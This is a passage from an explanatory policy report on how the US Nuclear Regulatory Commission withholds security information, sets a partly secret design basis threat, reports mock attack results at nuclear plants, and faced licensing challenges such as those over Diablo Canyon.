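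The NRC also made it easier for companies to ask for secrecy. A company that wants the agency to withhold commercial information must normally support its request with a sworn statement, called an affidavit. The agency waived this requirement for information on physical protection and, as Reyes noted, planned to keep doing so. He expected the amount withheld under section 2.390 to keep growing as companies and staff learned about the process.

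Reyes also told staff to honour any sensitive label that another agency had put on a document. Agencies probably need this rule to trust each other with information, but it means that the second agency does not have to consider whether the first was right. Most of these labels also had no expiry date. Classified documents have dates by which officials must declassify them or justify keeping them secret, but a document marked "Official Use Only" could keep its label until someone asked for the document.

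Agencies have reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. A county sheriff or a water company may need to know about a threat without having a security clearance, and a label lets officials share the information while asking the recipient to protect it. An agency must still find an exemption to refuse a public request for a labeled document. It can also publish a withheld document later, but it cannot take back one that is already on the internet.

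That last argument justifies caution when an official first reads a document. It weakens the longer the label stays, because it depends on someone reviewing the document again, which most of these systems did not require. In Erwin, that review came only after a serious accident and a complaint from Congress.

### How *Milner* narrowed the grounds for withholding

The NRC could also withhold many of its labelled documents from requesters under a broad reading of Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act. A federal appeals court had approved this reading, which lawyers called "High 2", in 1981. The 2005 task force recommended using it for the NRC's own studies of licensees' security, including many inspection reports. High 2 was convenient for an agency because once officials had found a risk that releasing information would help someone evade the law, they did not have to weigh the public's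 interest in it.

The task force also saw that High 2 might not last. Since September 2001, no appeals court had applied it to the kind of security information that the NRC withheld. In 2003 a court in Utah rejected it as grounds for withholding maps of the flooding that would follow a breach of the Hoover or Glen Canyon dam, but allowed the government to withhold them as law enforcement records under Exemption 7(F).

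The Supreme Court settled the question in March 2011. Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington state, had asked for maps and data showing how far an explosion in its ammunition stores might reach. The Navy refused under High 2, arguing that the maps would help someone plan an attack. By eight votes to one, the Court held that such maps had nothing to do with personnel. The justices accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in security and suggested that it could classify the maps, try Exemption 7(F) or ask Congress for a new law.

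*Milner* mattered most to the NRC for documents that the agency wrote itself and that were not Safeguards Information. Exemption 4 could still protect material from licensees, but not the agency's own analysis, because it covers only information obtained from outside the government. Exemption 7 was an uncertain substitute, because the task force's criteria had listed routine security inspection reports as an example of records that did not qualify as law enforcement information.

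A later case narrowed the gap. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, allowed a US agency to withhold emergency plans and flood maps for dams on the Mexican border. It held that law enforcement includes preventing attacks and keeping people safe, as well as investigating crimes. An agency that can describe its security work in these terms may therefore be able to withhold much of what High 2 used to cover. Still, under Exemption 7(F) it must now explain why release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone, and a requester can challenge that explanation in court.

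### One system for sensitive information

In November 2010 President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13556, which described the agencies' rules for labeling sensitive unclassified information as an "inefficient, confusing patchwork". The order created Controlled Unclassified Information to replace them and put the National Archives in charge. Agencies could use the new label only for information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy required or allowed them to protect. If there was significant doubt about whether something qualified, they were not to label it. The order also stated that the label had no bearing on whether a law required disclosure.

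The National Archives took almost six years to write the detailed rule. It was issued in September 2016 and was meant to replace more than 100 agency policies, as Morgan Lewis' *A Sunset for SUNSI* (2019) reported. An NRC staff paper noted that the rule would add self-inspection and oversight requirements that the agency's existing programme lacked. These requirements partly provide the central review missing from the old labels. Under the rule, agencies must also remove the label promptly when information no longer needs it, but there is no general expiry date. People who legitimately hold the information can challenge a label, but members of the public still have to use the Freedom of Information Act.

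The NRC has moved slowly to replace its labels other than Safeguards Information, which it planned to keep. It announced its policy in November 2021 (NRC, 2021). Morgan Lewis' *Sunset on SUNSI* (2021) gave the end of 2022 as the target for the switch, though the date might slip because the agency had not yet proposed the rule it needed. In December 2022 the NRC was still telling companies about its plans, which included formal agreements on how they would handle the information it shared with them. The old labels remain in force until the switch, and the agency was apparently still using them in 2026, since it marked the unpublished part of its report on 2025 security inspections "Security-Related Information".

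### The 2025 and 2026 changes to section 2.390

While the new system was pending, the NRC made it simpler for companies to request secrecy under its existing rules. Under Section 2.390, one factor in deciding whether commercial information was confidential had been whether its release would substantially harm the owner's competitive position. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, because it does not appear in the Freedom of Information Act. NRC's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) removed the factor from the regulations on 26 November 2025. The change took effect the same day, without public comment, because the agency classed it as procedural. The agency expected a small saving in paperwork and found no disadvantages.

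A second rule, published on 11 August 2026, goes further by removing the requirement that a company's affidavit state the harm that would result if the NRC released the information. The company must still identify the document, show where the information appears in it and give the legal basis for withholding it. According to the NRC (2026), the change would take effect on 26 October unless the agency received significant objections by 10 September.

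The two changes probably make little difference to documents on physical protection, because the NRC was already waiving the affidavit for those. They matter more for other commercial information about a plant, including technical material that bears on its safety. The first change was hard to avoid after the Supreme Court's decision. The second is more open to question, because the commissioners must still weigh the public's right to know the basis for a decision against the "demonstrated concern" for protecting the information. If a company does not have to describe the harm, the commissioners will sometimes have little evidence for the company's side, and a member of the public who wants to argue for release will not know what harm to dispute.

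## Setting a security standard whose details are secret

Secrecy affects how the NRC makes rules as well as which documents it publishes. Before a federal agency adopts a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires it to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. This process works only if people can read what the agency is proposing. The public can read a general description of the design basis threat, but not the numbers that largely determine how strong a plant's defences must be.

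### The published description and the withheld details

Section 73.1 of the NRC's regulations describes the attacks that nuclear facilities must be able to defend against. The agency revised this section in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), after the September 2001 attacks. Power reactors and certain fuel plants must be able to defeat sabotage that would release radiation. Those fuel plants must also be able to prevent the theft of material such as highly enriched uranium.

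The attackers know enough about the site to find the equipment they need to destroy. They may enter as one group through one entry point, as several groups through several, as individuals through separate ones, or in some combination. They may also use incapacitating agents and time a vehicle bomb, on land or water, to coincide with an armed assault.

The NRC lists the withheld numbers and the attackers' specific weapons and ammunition in "adversary characteristics documents", which are based largely on intelligence. After its periodic threat reviews, the agency can revise these documents without changing the regulation, as long as the new details fit the published wording.

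That wording fits a wide range of threats. The earlier regulation described an attack by "several persons" with weapons "up to and including" certain types. In 2007 the NRC removed the first phrase as too subjective and shortened the second to "including", so it can now require plants to prepare for a larger attack without amending the regulation. Presumably it could also let them prepare for a smaller one without the public knowing.

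### Orders first, public comment later

On 29 April 2003 the NRC strengthened the design basis threat by sending orders to licensees. It had consulted other government agencies and the industry, but it did not publish a proposal or invite public comment. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a community group in California, challenged the orders in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC.

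In Public Citizen's *Nuclear Agency Illegally Hid Information From the Public* (2004), the groups argued that states and the public should have had a chance to comment on what belonged in the rule, but they did not ask the NRC to publish the secret details. They pointed out that the NRC had taken almost a year and a half after the attacks to act, which weakened any claim that it had no time for comments. They also credited pressure from citizens' groups for the NRC's earlier decision to add vehicle bombs to the threat. In 1994, the NRC itself attributed that change to an intrusion at a nuclear plant, the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and new intelligence.

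No court decided whether the orders were lawful. The case became moot when the NRC agreed to write a regulation, as Public Citizen later recounted. In August 2005, Congress also required a regulation through the Energy Policy Act. It told the NRC to consider twelve factors, including the events of September 2001, attacks by large coordinated teams, help from several employees, and threats from the air and water, but it did not require the NRC to include any of them in the rule.

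The NRC proposed the rule in November 2005, in *Design Basis Threat* (2005), and the final rule took effect in April 2007, four years after the orders. By then the plants had changed their defences to comply with the orders, and the NRC did not expect the rule to require further changes to their security plans. As with much of the Safeguards Information rule, the public could comment only on a standard already in use.

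### Commenting without the numbers

The NRC received 919 comments, nearly all from individuals. About 820 supported barriers such as "beamhenge", a shield of steel beams and cables around a plant to stop an aircraft. Several others wanted plants to prepare for an attacking force comparable in size to the 19 hijackers of September 2001, and some suggested up to two dozen attackers.

In reply, the NRC disclosed its method but not its result. It had analysed the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks and looked separately at the few known attacks on protected facilities. It also noted that one official report had treated the hijackings as four separate but coordinated attacks, and the FBI as one act by four teams. This explains why 19 was not the obvious number, but it does not help readers judge the number the NRC chose.

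Some commenters argued that if the NRC could change the secret details without notice, it was making rules in secret. The agency answered that the published text contained every legal requirement and that the secret documents were unenforceable guidance on how to comply. It added that people had suggested numbers of attackers and amounts of explosives without seeing the secret figures.

That answer is correct about who may comment, but the comments are less useful than it implies. A person who proposes a particular number cannot know whether the secret number is already higher, or therefore whether there is anything to object to. The distinction between requirements and guidance is also less clear in practice than in law, because a plant cannot work out how many guards it needs from a rule that gives no number of attackers.

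Comments had more effect when people could see the wording they wanted to change. The published proposal described attackers who could operate "as one or more teams", and commenters warned that a licensee might read this as permission to prepare for only a single team. The NRC officially disagreed, but it rewrote the passage to require a defence against each kind of attack. It also agreed to name cyber attacks explicitly.

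Before the original comment period ended, the NRC gave the draft secret documents to licensees, who pay for the defences, and to their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. New Jersey and Illinois also obtained them after establishing a need to know. The agency said that licensees needed the documents to plan their defences, and that it had received no secret comments on the rule.

NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), the record of the commissioners' votes, includes an earlier draft of this explanation. According to the draft, the NRC had also shared the documents to get specific comments on them, and the timing had "admittedly caused some confusion". The published notice left out both points. Sharing the documents let licensees argue about the details, while residents could comment only on the general description. Licensees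 have an interest in a threat that is cheaper to defend against, and in 2006 congressional auditors who had seen the details raised concerns about the industry's influence on them.

The industry asked the NRC to make the secret documents part of the rule, so that the agency could not change them without a formal process. The NRC refused, partly because doing so might have exposed the documents to public disclosure. Licensees and their critics therefore had similar complaints about the agency's power to change the real standard on its own.

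Many commenters also questioned how the NRC set the upper limit of the threat. The agency's test was what a private security force could "reasonably be expected" to defend against. Commenters suspected that this was a way of considering cost, which the law forbids when the agency decides what adequate protection requires. The NRC denied this and pointed to legal limits on private guards' weapons and tactics. It refused to adopt detailed criteria because they would restrict its judgement.

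Commissioner Gregory Jaczko noted in his vote that the NRC had no public criteria for choosing the attackers' characteristics, and he proposed a public policy on how it made the decision. This was a good suggestion, because the NRC could have published its reasoning without publishing the numbers. His four colleagues approved the rule without such a policy. One of them, Edward McGaffigan, argued that the roughly 8,000 guards then at 64 sites could cope with far more attackers than the design basis threat included. He may have been right, but readers could not check his claim without knowing how many attackers the threat included.

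### What the court could review

Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace challenged the 2007 rule too, this time with the State of New York. They mainly objected that the rule did not require plants to defend against an attack from the air. In its brief, Public Citizen also argued that the NRC had never adequately explained how it determined what a private force could reasonably be expected to defend against. The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009).

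A court reviewing a rule of this kind asks whether the agency considered what Congress told it to consider, whether it ignored an important part of the problem, and whether its explanation is plausible and consistent with the evidence. The court does not decide what the best rule would be. The Ninth Circuit could judge much of this from the published notice. It found that the NRC had considered air attacks, as the 2005 law required, and had given reasons for excluding them. In the majority's view, a hijacked aircraft is more like a missile than like a truck, because guards could stop it only with anti-aircraft weapons, which they are not allowed to have.

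The challengers also argued that the NRC should not have relied on information the public could not see. All three judges rejected this argument. Agencies must normally disclose the facts behind a rule, but the Atomic Energy Act specifically allows the NRC to withhold Safeguards Information. The court added that the agency could use its own files and expertise as well as the public comments.

The judges disagreed about how far to trust the NRC's account of evidence it had not fully published. The agency had studied the effect of a large aircraft crash at a limited number of plants and reported that a crash was unlikely to damage the reactor core and then release harmful radiation. The majority accepted that the NRC could plausibly rely on other agencies to prevent most attacks and on emergency measures to limit the damage from the rest. Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on this point, objecting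 that the NRC's conclusion contradicted every study in the record, including some the agency had commissioned. Those studies had found that some plants might not withstand the impact of a commercial jet.

Thomas identified a weakness in this kind of review. If an agency's unpublished studies support its decision and the available ones do not, a judge who sees only the available ones must either trust the agency or ask it for more. But the challengers also lost because courts give the NRC unusually wide discretion on technical questions, and these judges might well have upheld the rule even if they had seen everything.

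The majority also found nothing in the record to support the claim that cost had shaped the rule. But the NRC had conceded in its 2007 notice that cost might affect how it dealt with "specific aspects of implementation" in its secret guidance. It would have been very hard for an outsider to establish whether cost had also affected the numbers.

### The 2026 proposal

Under the June 2026 proposal, licensees would still have to defend against the design basis threat but would have much more freedom in how they do it. The NRC would remove the minimum of ten armed responders, allow reliance on off-site forces, and delete many detailed requirements for barriers, searches, lighting and training. It would keep many of the deleted requirements in guidance, in some cases as "voluntary considerations".

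The NRC mainly argues that licensees should have to achieve a result rather than follow a fixed method. It says modern sensors can detect intruders better than guards can in the dim light that the current rule requires. It would cut tactical drills from four a year to two because it considers the plants' training programmes mature and effective. Each guard would have to take part in one of the licensee's own mock attacks every three years instead of every year, though the licensee would still hold at least one full exercise annually. The agency also wants rules that suit new reactor designs.

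Outsiders can assess some of this reasoning, but usually not how it applies to a particular plant:

| Proposed change | What outsiders can assess | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum of ten armed responders | Whether one minimum suits every reactor | The number of guards at each plant and of attackers in the threat |
| Reliance on police or other off-site forces | The roads, and the police force's legal powers | Planned arrival times and how long the plant could hold out |
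| No fixed lighting level | Whether sensors generally work better than guards' eyes | How well a plant's own sensors cover its boundary |
| Fewer drills and exercises | Research on how quickly people lose skills | How each plant's guards have performed in detail |
| Exemption if attackers could not achieve any target set | The radiation dose that the plant must not exceed | The plant's analysis of what attackers could destroy |

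The minimum of ten armed responders is weak evidence that a plant is secure, since ten might be too many for one reactor and too few for another. It is useful because it is public and applies to every reactor site, so a plant with nine responders breaks the rule whatever the secret threat contains. Without this official minimum, the public could only ask whether a plant had enough guards to defeat an attack of unknown size.

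Moving requirements into guidance would have a similar effect. In 2007 the NRC defended its secret guidance by explaining that guidance is not legally enforceable. The details it now wants to move would also become unenforceable. A licensee could depart from them if it still met the broader standard, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it met that standard. The NRC would review a new applicant's methods before approving its security plan. At existing plants, it would use inspections to check changes made under the new criteria, and it withholds many details of its inspections.

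People had 30 days, until 27 July, to comment on the 2026 proposal. In 2005 the NRC had allowed 75 days for a much narrower rule, then added 30 more at the Nuclear Energy Institute's request. The 2026 proposal ran to 253 pages and also covered drug testing, guards' working hours and the storage of used fuel. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) called it an "omnibus" overhaul and said the agency was issuing rules so quickly that they were hard to track. The proposal was one of eight with comment periods in July and August, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. The NRC planned a public meeting, but a month is not long for a residents' group to work out which changes matter to its local plant.

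The Union of Concerned Scientists remained a prominent critic after the comment period closed. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, compared the agency's approach to its attitude just before the 2001 attacks. Critics can use public documents to show that the proposal would remove protections the NRC once required, but not that a particular plant could no longer defeat the design basis threat. The NRC can compare a plant's plan with the secret numbers, but it cannot publish the comparison to answer its critics.

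## What the public is told about mock attacks and security inspections

Mock attacks are the most direct test of whether a plant's guards could defeat the design basis threat. In the 1990s, people outside the NRC could learn the results. By 1998 the agency had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of them (47 per cent), the guards could not stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown, according to Lyman. The owners had strengthened their defences beforehand. GAO's figures for 1991 to 2001 give a lower rate, 29 of 80 visits (36 per cent).

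The NRC ended its mock attacks in the summer of 1998 and reinstated them after staff who objected went to the press. It then considered a proposal from the Nuclear Energy Institute to let plants run their own exercises while the agency watched. Lyman, who has long argued for stricter testing, believes the NRC would have adopted this plan if the attacks of September 2001 had not made weaker security politically unpopular. After those attacks, the NRC suspended the mock attacks to avoid distracting guards during a high alert.

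### The decision to withhold findings

The NRC took its website offline in 2001, and staff put the published security ratings back online after reviewing them, as the Union of Concerned Scientists recalled in *UCS Comments on Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency* (2008). In August 2004 the commissioners told staff to stop publishing security findings, including figures for the whole industry. NRC chairman Nils Diaz said in a press release that September that the commissioners had deliberated "for many months" over the balance between openness and the risk of misuse (NRC, 2004).

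In an October reply to letters of complaint, the agency gave its main reason for no longer publishing the findings, which was that terrorists could use them to choose a target, even if the public saw only a colour for each area of security (NRC, 2004). That concern is reasonable for a plant with a current weakness, but the agency left its older ratings online, up to the first quarter of 2004. Tracy (2004), the NRC's director of nuclear security, told Public Citizen that people had already seen those ratings, and that they should be less useful to an attacker because they were old and the problems had been corrected. New findings also grow old, and licensees correct those problems too, so this explanation supports delaying publication better than ending it.

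Public Citizen had also asked what prompted the change. Tracy cited the threat since September 2001 and the agency's recognition "in hindsight" that it had published too much, but no particular event. That answer does not explain why staff had decided after the 2001 attacks that the ratings were safe to restore. The Union of Concerned Scientists suspected that the commissioners feared bad publicity from the full mock attacks due to resume in November 2004. The timing fits, but the group offered no direct evidence.

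### Section 170D and the return of some information

In August 2005 Congress added section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the NRC must evaluate security at least once every three years at each facility in the classes it selects. The evaluations must include force-on-force exercises that simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable". The NRC must also mitigate conflicts of interest that could affect the results and make sure that licensees correct serious defects. It had already moved from testing each plant about every eight years to every three, so the law mainly prevented it from returning to the longer interval.

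Section 170D also requires a yearly report to Congress on "the results of each security response evaluation" and any corrective action. The law does not specify which information belongs in the classified version and which in the unclassified one, and it does not require the NRC to publish either. The agency can therefore give Congress the results for each plant and give the public only the totals.

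The first yearly report appeared in 2006, and the commissioners relaxed the 2004 policy at about the same time. For inspection reports issued after 8 May 2006, the NRC began publishing the cover letters, which show whether inspectors found a problem but not what it was. Under the earlier restrictions, when people reported security concerns to the agency, staff could not tell them enough to show that anyone had dealt with the problem. Some of these people took their concerns to politicians or the public instead, as NRC (2007) acknowledged in its second yearly report.

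That report also described a lesson from a mock attack without naming the plant. The attackers found the keys to a guard vehicle in an unprotected area and used the vehicle in their assault. The guards still won, and the licensee changed its procedures. The example gives readers some idea of what the exercises test and how plants respond. The public report on 2025 has no similar example.

### The 2008 consultation

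In 2008 the NRC asked how it could be more open about its security inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists accepted that the 2001 attacks justified publishing less, but it wanted the NRC to publish the ratings and findings again. Licensees have to correct a weakness at once or compensate for it, for example with extra guards. The group argued that the NRC could therefore publish a finding safely once the licensee had done so, unless the NRC doubted that the temporary measures worked.

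This argument is strong for a single fault, such as a broken alarm, but weaker for a series of findings, which might show an attacker that a plant is badly run even after it has fixed each one. The group answered that the old system had revealed very little. In 2002, for instance, the NRC's website showed that the Vermont Yankee plant had a yellow security finding, the second most serious colour. The entry mentioned "response strategy weaknesses" without describing them and added that an NRC specialist had confirmed the temporary measures.

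The group also showed that companies disagreed about what was sensitive. In December 2007 the NRC publicly asked licensees five questions about whether their guards stayed attentive. Exelon's answers were entirely public, while the Tennessee Valley Authority's were entirely secret, including the cover letter. Some answers may have been more sensitive than others, but that probably doesn't explain why the cover letter was secret.

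The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2008), which investigates government misconduct, objected that the yearly report was no use to people who wanted to know about their local plant. It wanted the NRC to disclose each failed exercise, with the causes, the damage attackers could have done and how the licensee had fixed the problem. It argued that publicity would make other plants more careful, as it had after films emerged of guards asleep at the Peach Bottom plant.

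The NRC has since done some of what these groups wanted. The Union of Concerned Scientists had asked it to publish yearly totals as well as the three-year ones, and the procedure that determines a finding's colour. The agency now gives yearly figures and has published its *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process*, the procedure for grading guards' performance in mock attacks. It still does not publish the details of each plant's findings.

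### How a finding becomes a number

If inspectors discovered in 2025 that a plant had not properly controlled who could enter a secure area, they would first rate the problem as green (very low security significance), white (low to moderate), yellow (substantial) or red (high). The NRC instead gives some violations, such as those that were wilful or obstructed its oversight, a severity level from I (the most serious) to IV. It uses these levels for all violations at plants that make fuel from highly enriched uranium.

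The public cover letter discloses that there was a finding. An online table shows whether the plant's security findings are green or "greater than green", but not whether a more serious one is white, yellow or red. The yearly report counts the finding as one of 64, and as one of three about access control at power plants. The description goes to Congress in a separate enclosure. Readers would therefore learn less about Vermont Yankee's yellow finding today than they did in 2002, because they would not be told its exact colour or its general subject.

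A failed mock attack is even harder to recognise. All eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 resulted in green findings, the same colour as a minor lapse. The licensee must correct the problem whatever the colour, but a green finding does not by itself move a plant out of the top performance category. NRC (2026) announced that 90 of 95 reactors had reached this category for 2025, but these could include reactors whose guards had failed a mock attack.

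In his letter to Congress accompanying the 2025 report, NRC chairman Ho Nieh wrote that there was nothing classified to report, as the agency had written for 2024. The NRC still withheld the enclosure and asked Congress to restrict it to people with a need to know. Unclassified information can be dangerous, but if someone requested the enclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency would need an exemption other than the one for classified records to withhold it.

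### The totals from 2005 to 2025

These figures come from the chairman's letters and the yearly reports, including the NRC's *Annual Status Report on the Results of the Security Inspection Program* for 2005 and its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2023.

| Year | Security inspections | Findings | Findings above the lowest level | Mock attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 141 | 104 | 5 | 23 inspections, no totals for outcomes |
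| 2006 | 298 | 73 | 6 | 21 inspections, no complete target set lost |
| 2023 | 184 | 168 | 2 | 35 exercises: 33 effective, 1 ineffective, 1 indeterminate |
| 2024 | 180 | 123 | 2 | 19 inspections, no ineffective exercises |
| 2025 | 162 | 64 | 2 | 33 exercises: 30 effective, 1 marginal, 2 ineffective |

The first row covers 14 months. The NRC's summary for that period listed a total of 114 findings, but its breakdown adds up to 104. The discrepancy is probably a mistake, though outsiders could not check it against the inspection reports.

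The categories have also changed. The early totals left out the fuel plants, whose 2006 results were in the classified version. For 2014, Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* reported one failure to protect target set components in 23 exercises. By the time it reported on 2017, the NRC was also counting marginal results, and there were three that year, according to Daily Energy Insider's *NRC releases unclassified report on nuclear security inspections in 2017*. An exercise is indeterminate if something went wrong with the test itself, so that inspectors could not judge the outcome.

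Cybersecurity inspections, which joined the regular programme in 2022, produced 94 of the 165 findings at power plants in 2023 and 41 of the 61 in 2025. Findings from other inspections fell from 71 to 20 over those two years. Plants may have improved, but the NRC was also inspecting less. In June 2025 it told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of items that their procedures required, unless a plant performed badly. A lapse in government funding then halted routine inspections for about six weeks. The agency attributed the drop in findings from 2024 partly to its new approach to inspections.

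### Two ineffective exercises out of 33

In 2025, two of the NRC's 33 exercises (6 per cent) were ineffective. If every exercise had the same independent chance of an ineffective result, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would be roughly 1 to 20 per cent, a wide range because there were so few exercises. Even if the true rate were 12 per cent, the NRC would record two or fewer ineffective exercises in more than one year out of five. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the agency normally ran two exercises at each site, and guards who do badly in one may be more likely to do badly in the other.

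The share of exercises rated ineffective doubled from 3 per cent in 2023 to 6 per cent in 2025, a difference of one exercise. The NRC describes the number of ineffective exercises since 2018 as stable, at zero to two a year. That is accurate, but guards could become considerably better or worse without the yearly count clearly showing it.

The total is even less useful to someone who lives near a particular plant. The NRC inspected 18 sites in 2025, and the two ineffective exercises could have been at one site or two. A resident who knew only that the local plant was among the 18 could put the chance that it had failed at 6 to 11 per cent. The cover letter might narrow this down by showing whether inspectors had made a finding. But they made five findings during mock attack inspections at power plants, so a finding would not necessarily mean that the guards had failed. If the NRC had not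 inspected the plant that year, the total would contain no information about it.

The percentage also depends on how demanding the exercises were. Power Magazine found the 2014 results reassuring compared with those of airport screeners, who had reportedly missed 95 per cent of mock weapons and explosives, but it acknowledged that the tests were different. That difference matters because guards could pass every exercise if the mock attacks were easy enough.

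POGO argued in 2008 that the mock attacks were too easy. It claimed that plants had six to eight months' notice, chose which guards to test and knew roughly when the attack would start. POGO also doubted the NRC's low failure totals, because one of its staff had watched more than 50 exercises at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites and seen failures at most of them. The NRC replied in its yearly reports that a plant needs notice to arrange a second set of guards, so that it remains protected during the exercise. This explains why there is some notice, but a test with notice cannot show how guards would respond to a complete surprise.

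### Wackenhut as guard and attacker

The result of an exercise also depends on the attackers. Licensees used to assemble their own teams, sometimes from guards at the plant under test. In 2004 the NRC decided to replace these teams with one trained force. It considered using federal personnel but chose to let the industry supply the team. The Nuclear Energy Institute hired Wackenhut, a company that already guarded many nuclear plants. Wackenhut would be testing its own guards at some sites, and it had a commercial interest in their success.

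In its October 2004 reply, the NRC argued that Wackenhut's knowledge of nuclear plants would make its mock attackers more capable. The attackers' manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, separately from the guards' managers. The team would include people from plants that other companies guarded, and nobody would take part in an exercise at their own plant. The NRC would judge the exercises itself and could create its own mock attack force if the arrangement failed.

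These rules reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it. An attacker could still face Wackenhut guards at another plant, and the chief executive was ultimately responsible for both sides. By the first yearly report, Wackenhut employees made up 73 per cent of the team. The arrangement was nevertheless better than letting a plant's own guards play the attackers, and the NRC found the new team more capable and consistent. Section 170D, passed the following year, left the NRC to decide which safeguards against conflicts of interest were "necessary and appropriate".

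From November 2004 to the end of 2006, mock attackers did not destroy a complete target set in any of 128 exercises at 43 sites. In the 1990s, nearly half of the tested plants had failed. Plants had strengthened their defences since then, but the public cannot tell from the published totals how much of the improvement came from better guards and how much from less effective attackers. Using a government team as the attackers would have removed this doubt. The NRC used one from the Energy Department's Office of Naval Reactors at the fuel plants in 2006, because the industry's team lacked the necessary clearances.

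### The changes of July 2026

The NRC introduced most of a new inspection programme on 1 July 2026. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), by the agency's most senior staff official, had proposed cutting inspection hours by about half. The commissioners approved most of the plan in April (Safford, 2026). Two new procedures replace eight of the previous eleven. Inspectors will check cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, and controls on nuclear material only when needed, as *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) also reported. The number of findings may therefore fall again even if security does not improve.

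Licensees can now write the scenarios for their own mock attacks. The NRC chooses the targets, the directions of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and it must approve the scenarios. King also told the commissioners that staff would evaluate an industry scoring system that limits how many of the design basis threat's features an exercise can combine. He said staff would stop using exercises to test certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. He expected the exercises to become more realistic, but acknowledged that people might think the exercises no longer tested the whole threat.

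King's proposal to drop the words "effective" and "ineffective" is the change that matters most for the public record. A failed exercise would no longer be a finding in itself, although the licensee would still have to correct any weakness. He argued that pauses and simulations can distort the result, and that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios. The nuclear industry agreed. The change may well help guards learn from their mistakes, but King noted that the yearly report would need a new format because the NRC would no longer formally decide the outcomes. The 2025 figures may be the last for a full year that show how many exercises the guards failed. The NRC could still report how often attackers destroyed a complete target set, as it did for 2006, without declaring a winner or loser.

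The commissioners rejected King's recommendation to run two exercises at each inspection. He had warned that a single exercise might end quickly or test only a narrow kind of attack. They kept one exercise run by the NRC and one run by the licensee under NRC observation. The NRC plans to switch after 2028 to observing one exercise run by the licensee, which is much like what the industry proposed before September 2001.

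The NRC argued in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) that the new programme keeps the basic goals of inspection at about half the cost and concentrates on the most important security activities. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, Lyman called the planned replacement a "stage-managed event". He later described it as legally dubious and pointed out that NRC staff had not offered it to the commissioners as an option.

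Section 170D requires the NRC to "conduct" the security evaluations, which must include mock attacks, but it does not expressly require the agency to run the attacks itself. The NRC could argue that watching and assessing a licensee's exercise is enough. It would still have to mitigate conflicts of interest, which will be harder when the company being tested also organises the test. Staff must give the commissioners a plan for the change by June 2028.

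## Terrorism in licensing hearings and the Diablo Canyon cases

Rulemaking sets the standard for every plant, while a licensing hearing lets people challenge a particular facility. After September 2001, several states and citizens' groups used these hearings to ask what a terrorist attack would do to the surrounding area. One group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, spent nine years contesting the storage of used fuel at Diablo Canyon, a plant on the California coast. It won a ruling that the NRC could not refuse to study such attacks, but it never saw the evidence behind the study that followed.

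### How a group challenges a licence

When a company applies for a licence, the NRC publishes a notice inviting requests for a hearing. A group that responds must show that it has standing, meaning the licence could harm its interests. It must also submit at least one admissible "contention", a specific claim that something in the application or the agency's review is wrong. The claim must matter to the licensing decision, be supported by facts or expert opinion, and show a genuine dispute.

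A three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board decides whether to admit each contention and holds the hearing. The losing side can ask the commissioners to review the decision and then go to a federal appeals court. Some requests never reach a hearing. In *Memorandum and Order* (2024), for example, a board refused to hold a hearing on extending Diablo Canyon's reactor licences by twenty years and closed the case.

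A contention normally cannot challenge the NRC's regulations. A group can raise a security problem at a particular site if no rule covers it, but it cannot argue in a hearing that the design basis threat is too weak. Opponents therefore turned to environmental law, which imposes a separate duty on the agency.

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major decision before making it, and to inform the public. It does not require them to choose the least harmful option. An agency can begin with a short environmental assessment. If this shows that the effects will not be significant, the agency can stop there. Otherwise it must prepare a much more detailed environmental impact statement.

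### A duty to study what an agency need not publish

The Act makes the release of impact statements subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so an agency may have to study something that it can keep secret. The Supreme Court explained this in 1981 in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*. The Navy had built 48 ammunition magazines in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons, but its rules forbade it to say whether they did. An appeals court ordered it to publish a "hypothetical" impact statement discussing the risks without confirming that any weapons were there.

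The Supreme Court reversed that order. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the Act's two aims, informed decisions and public disclosure, do not always go together. If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons at the site, it would have to consider the environmental consequences internally, even if it could publish nothing. But since the existence of any such proposal was secret, no court could determine whether the Navy had complied. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but stressed that agencies should still release any unclassified parts they could separate out.

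Both sides in the Diablo Canyon dispute later relied on *Weinberger*. The case supports opponents of a licence because secrecy does not cancel an agency's duty to study environmental effects, but it also supports the agency because outsiders may be unable to check whether the study was adequate.

### The NRC's refusal to study terrorism

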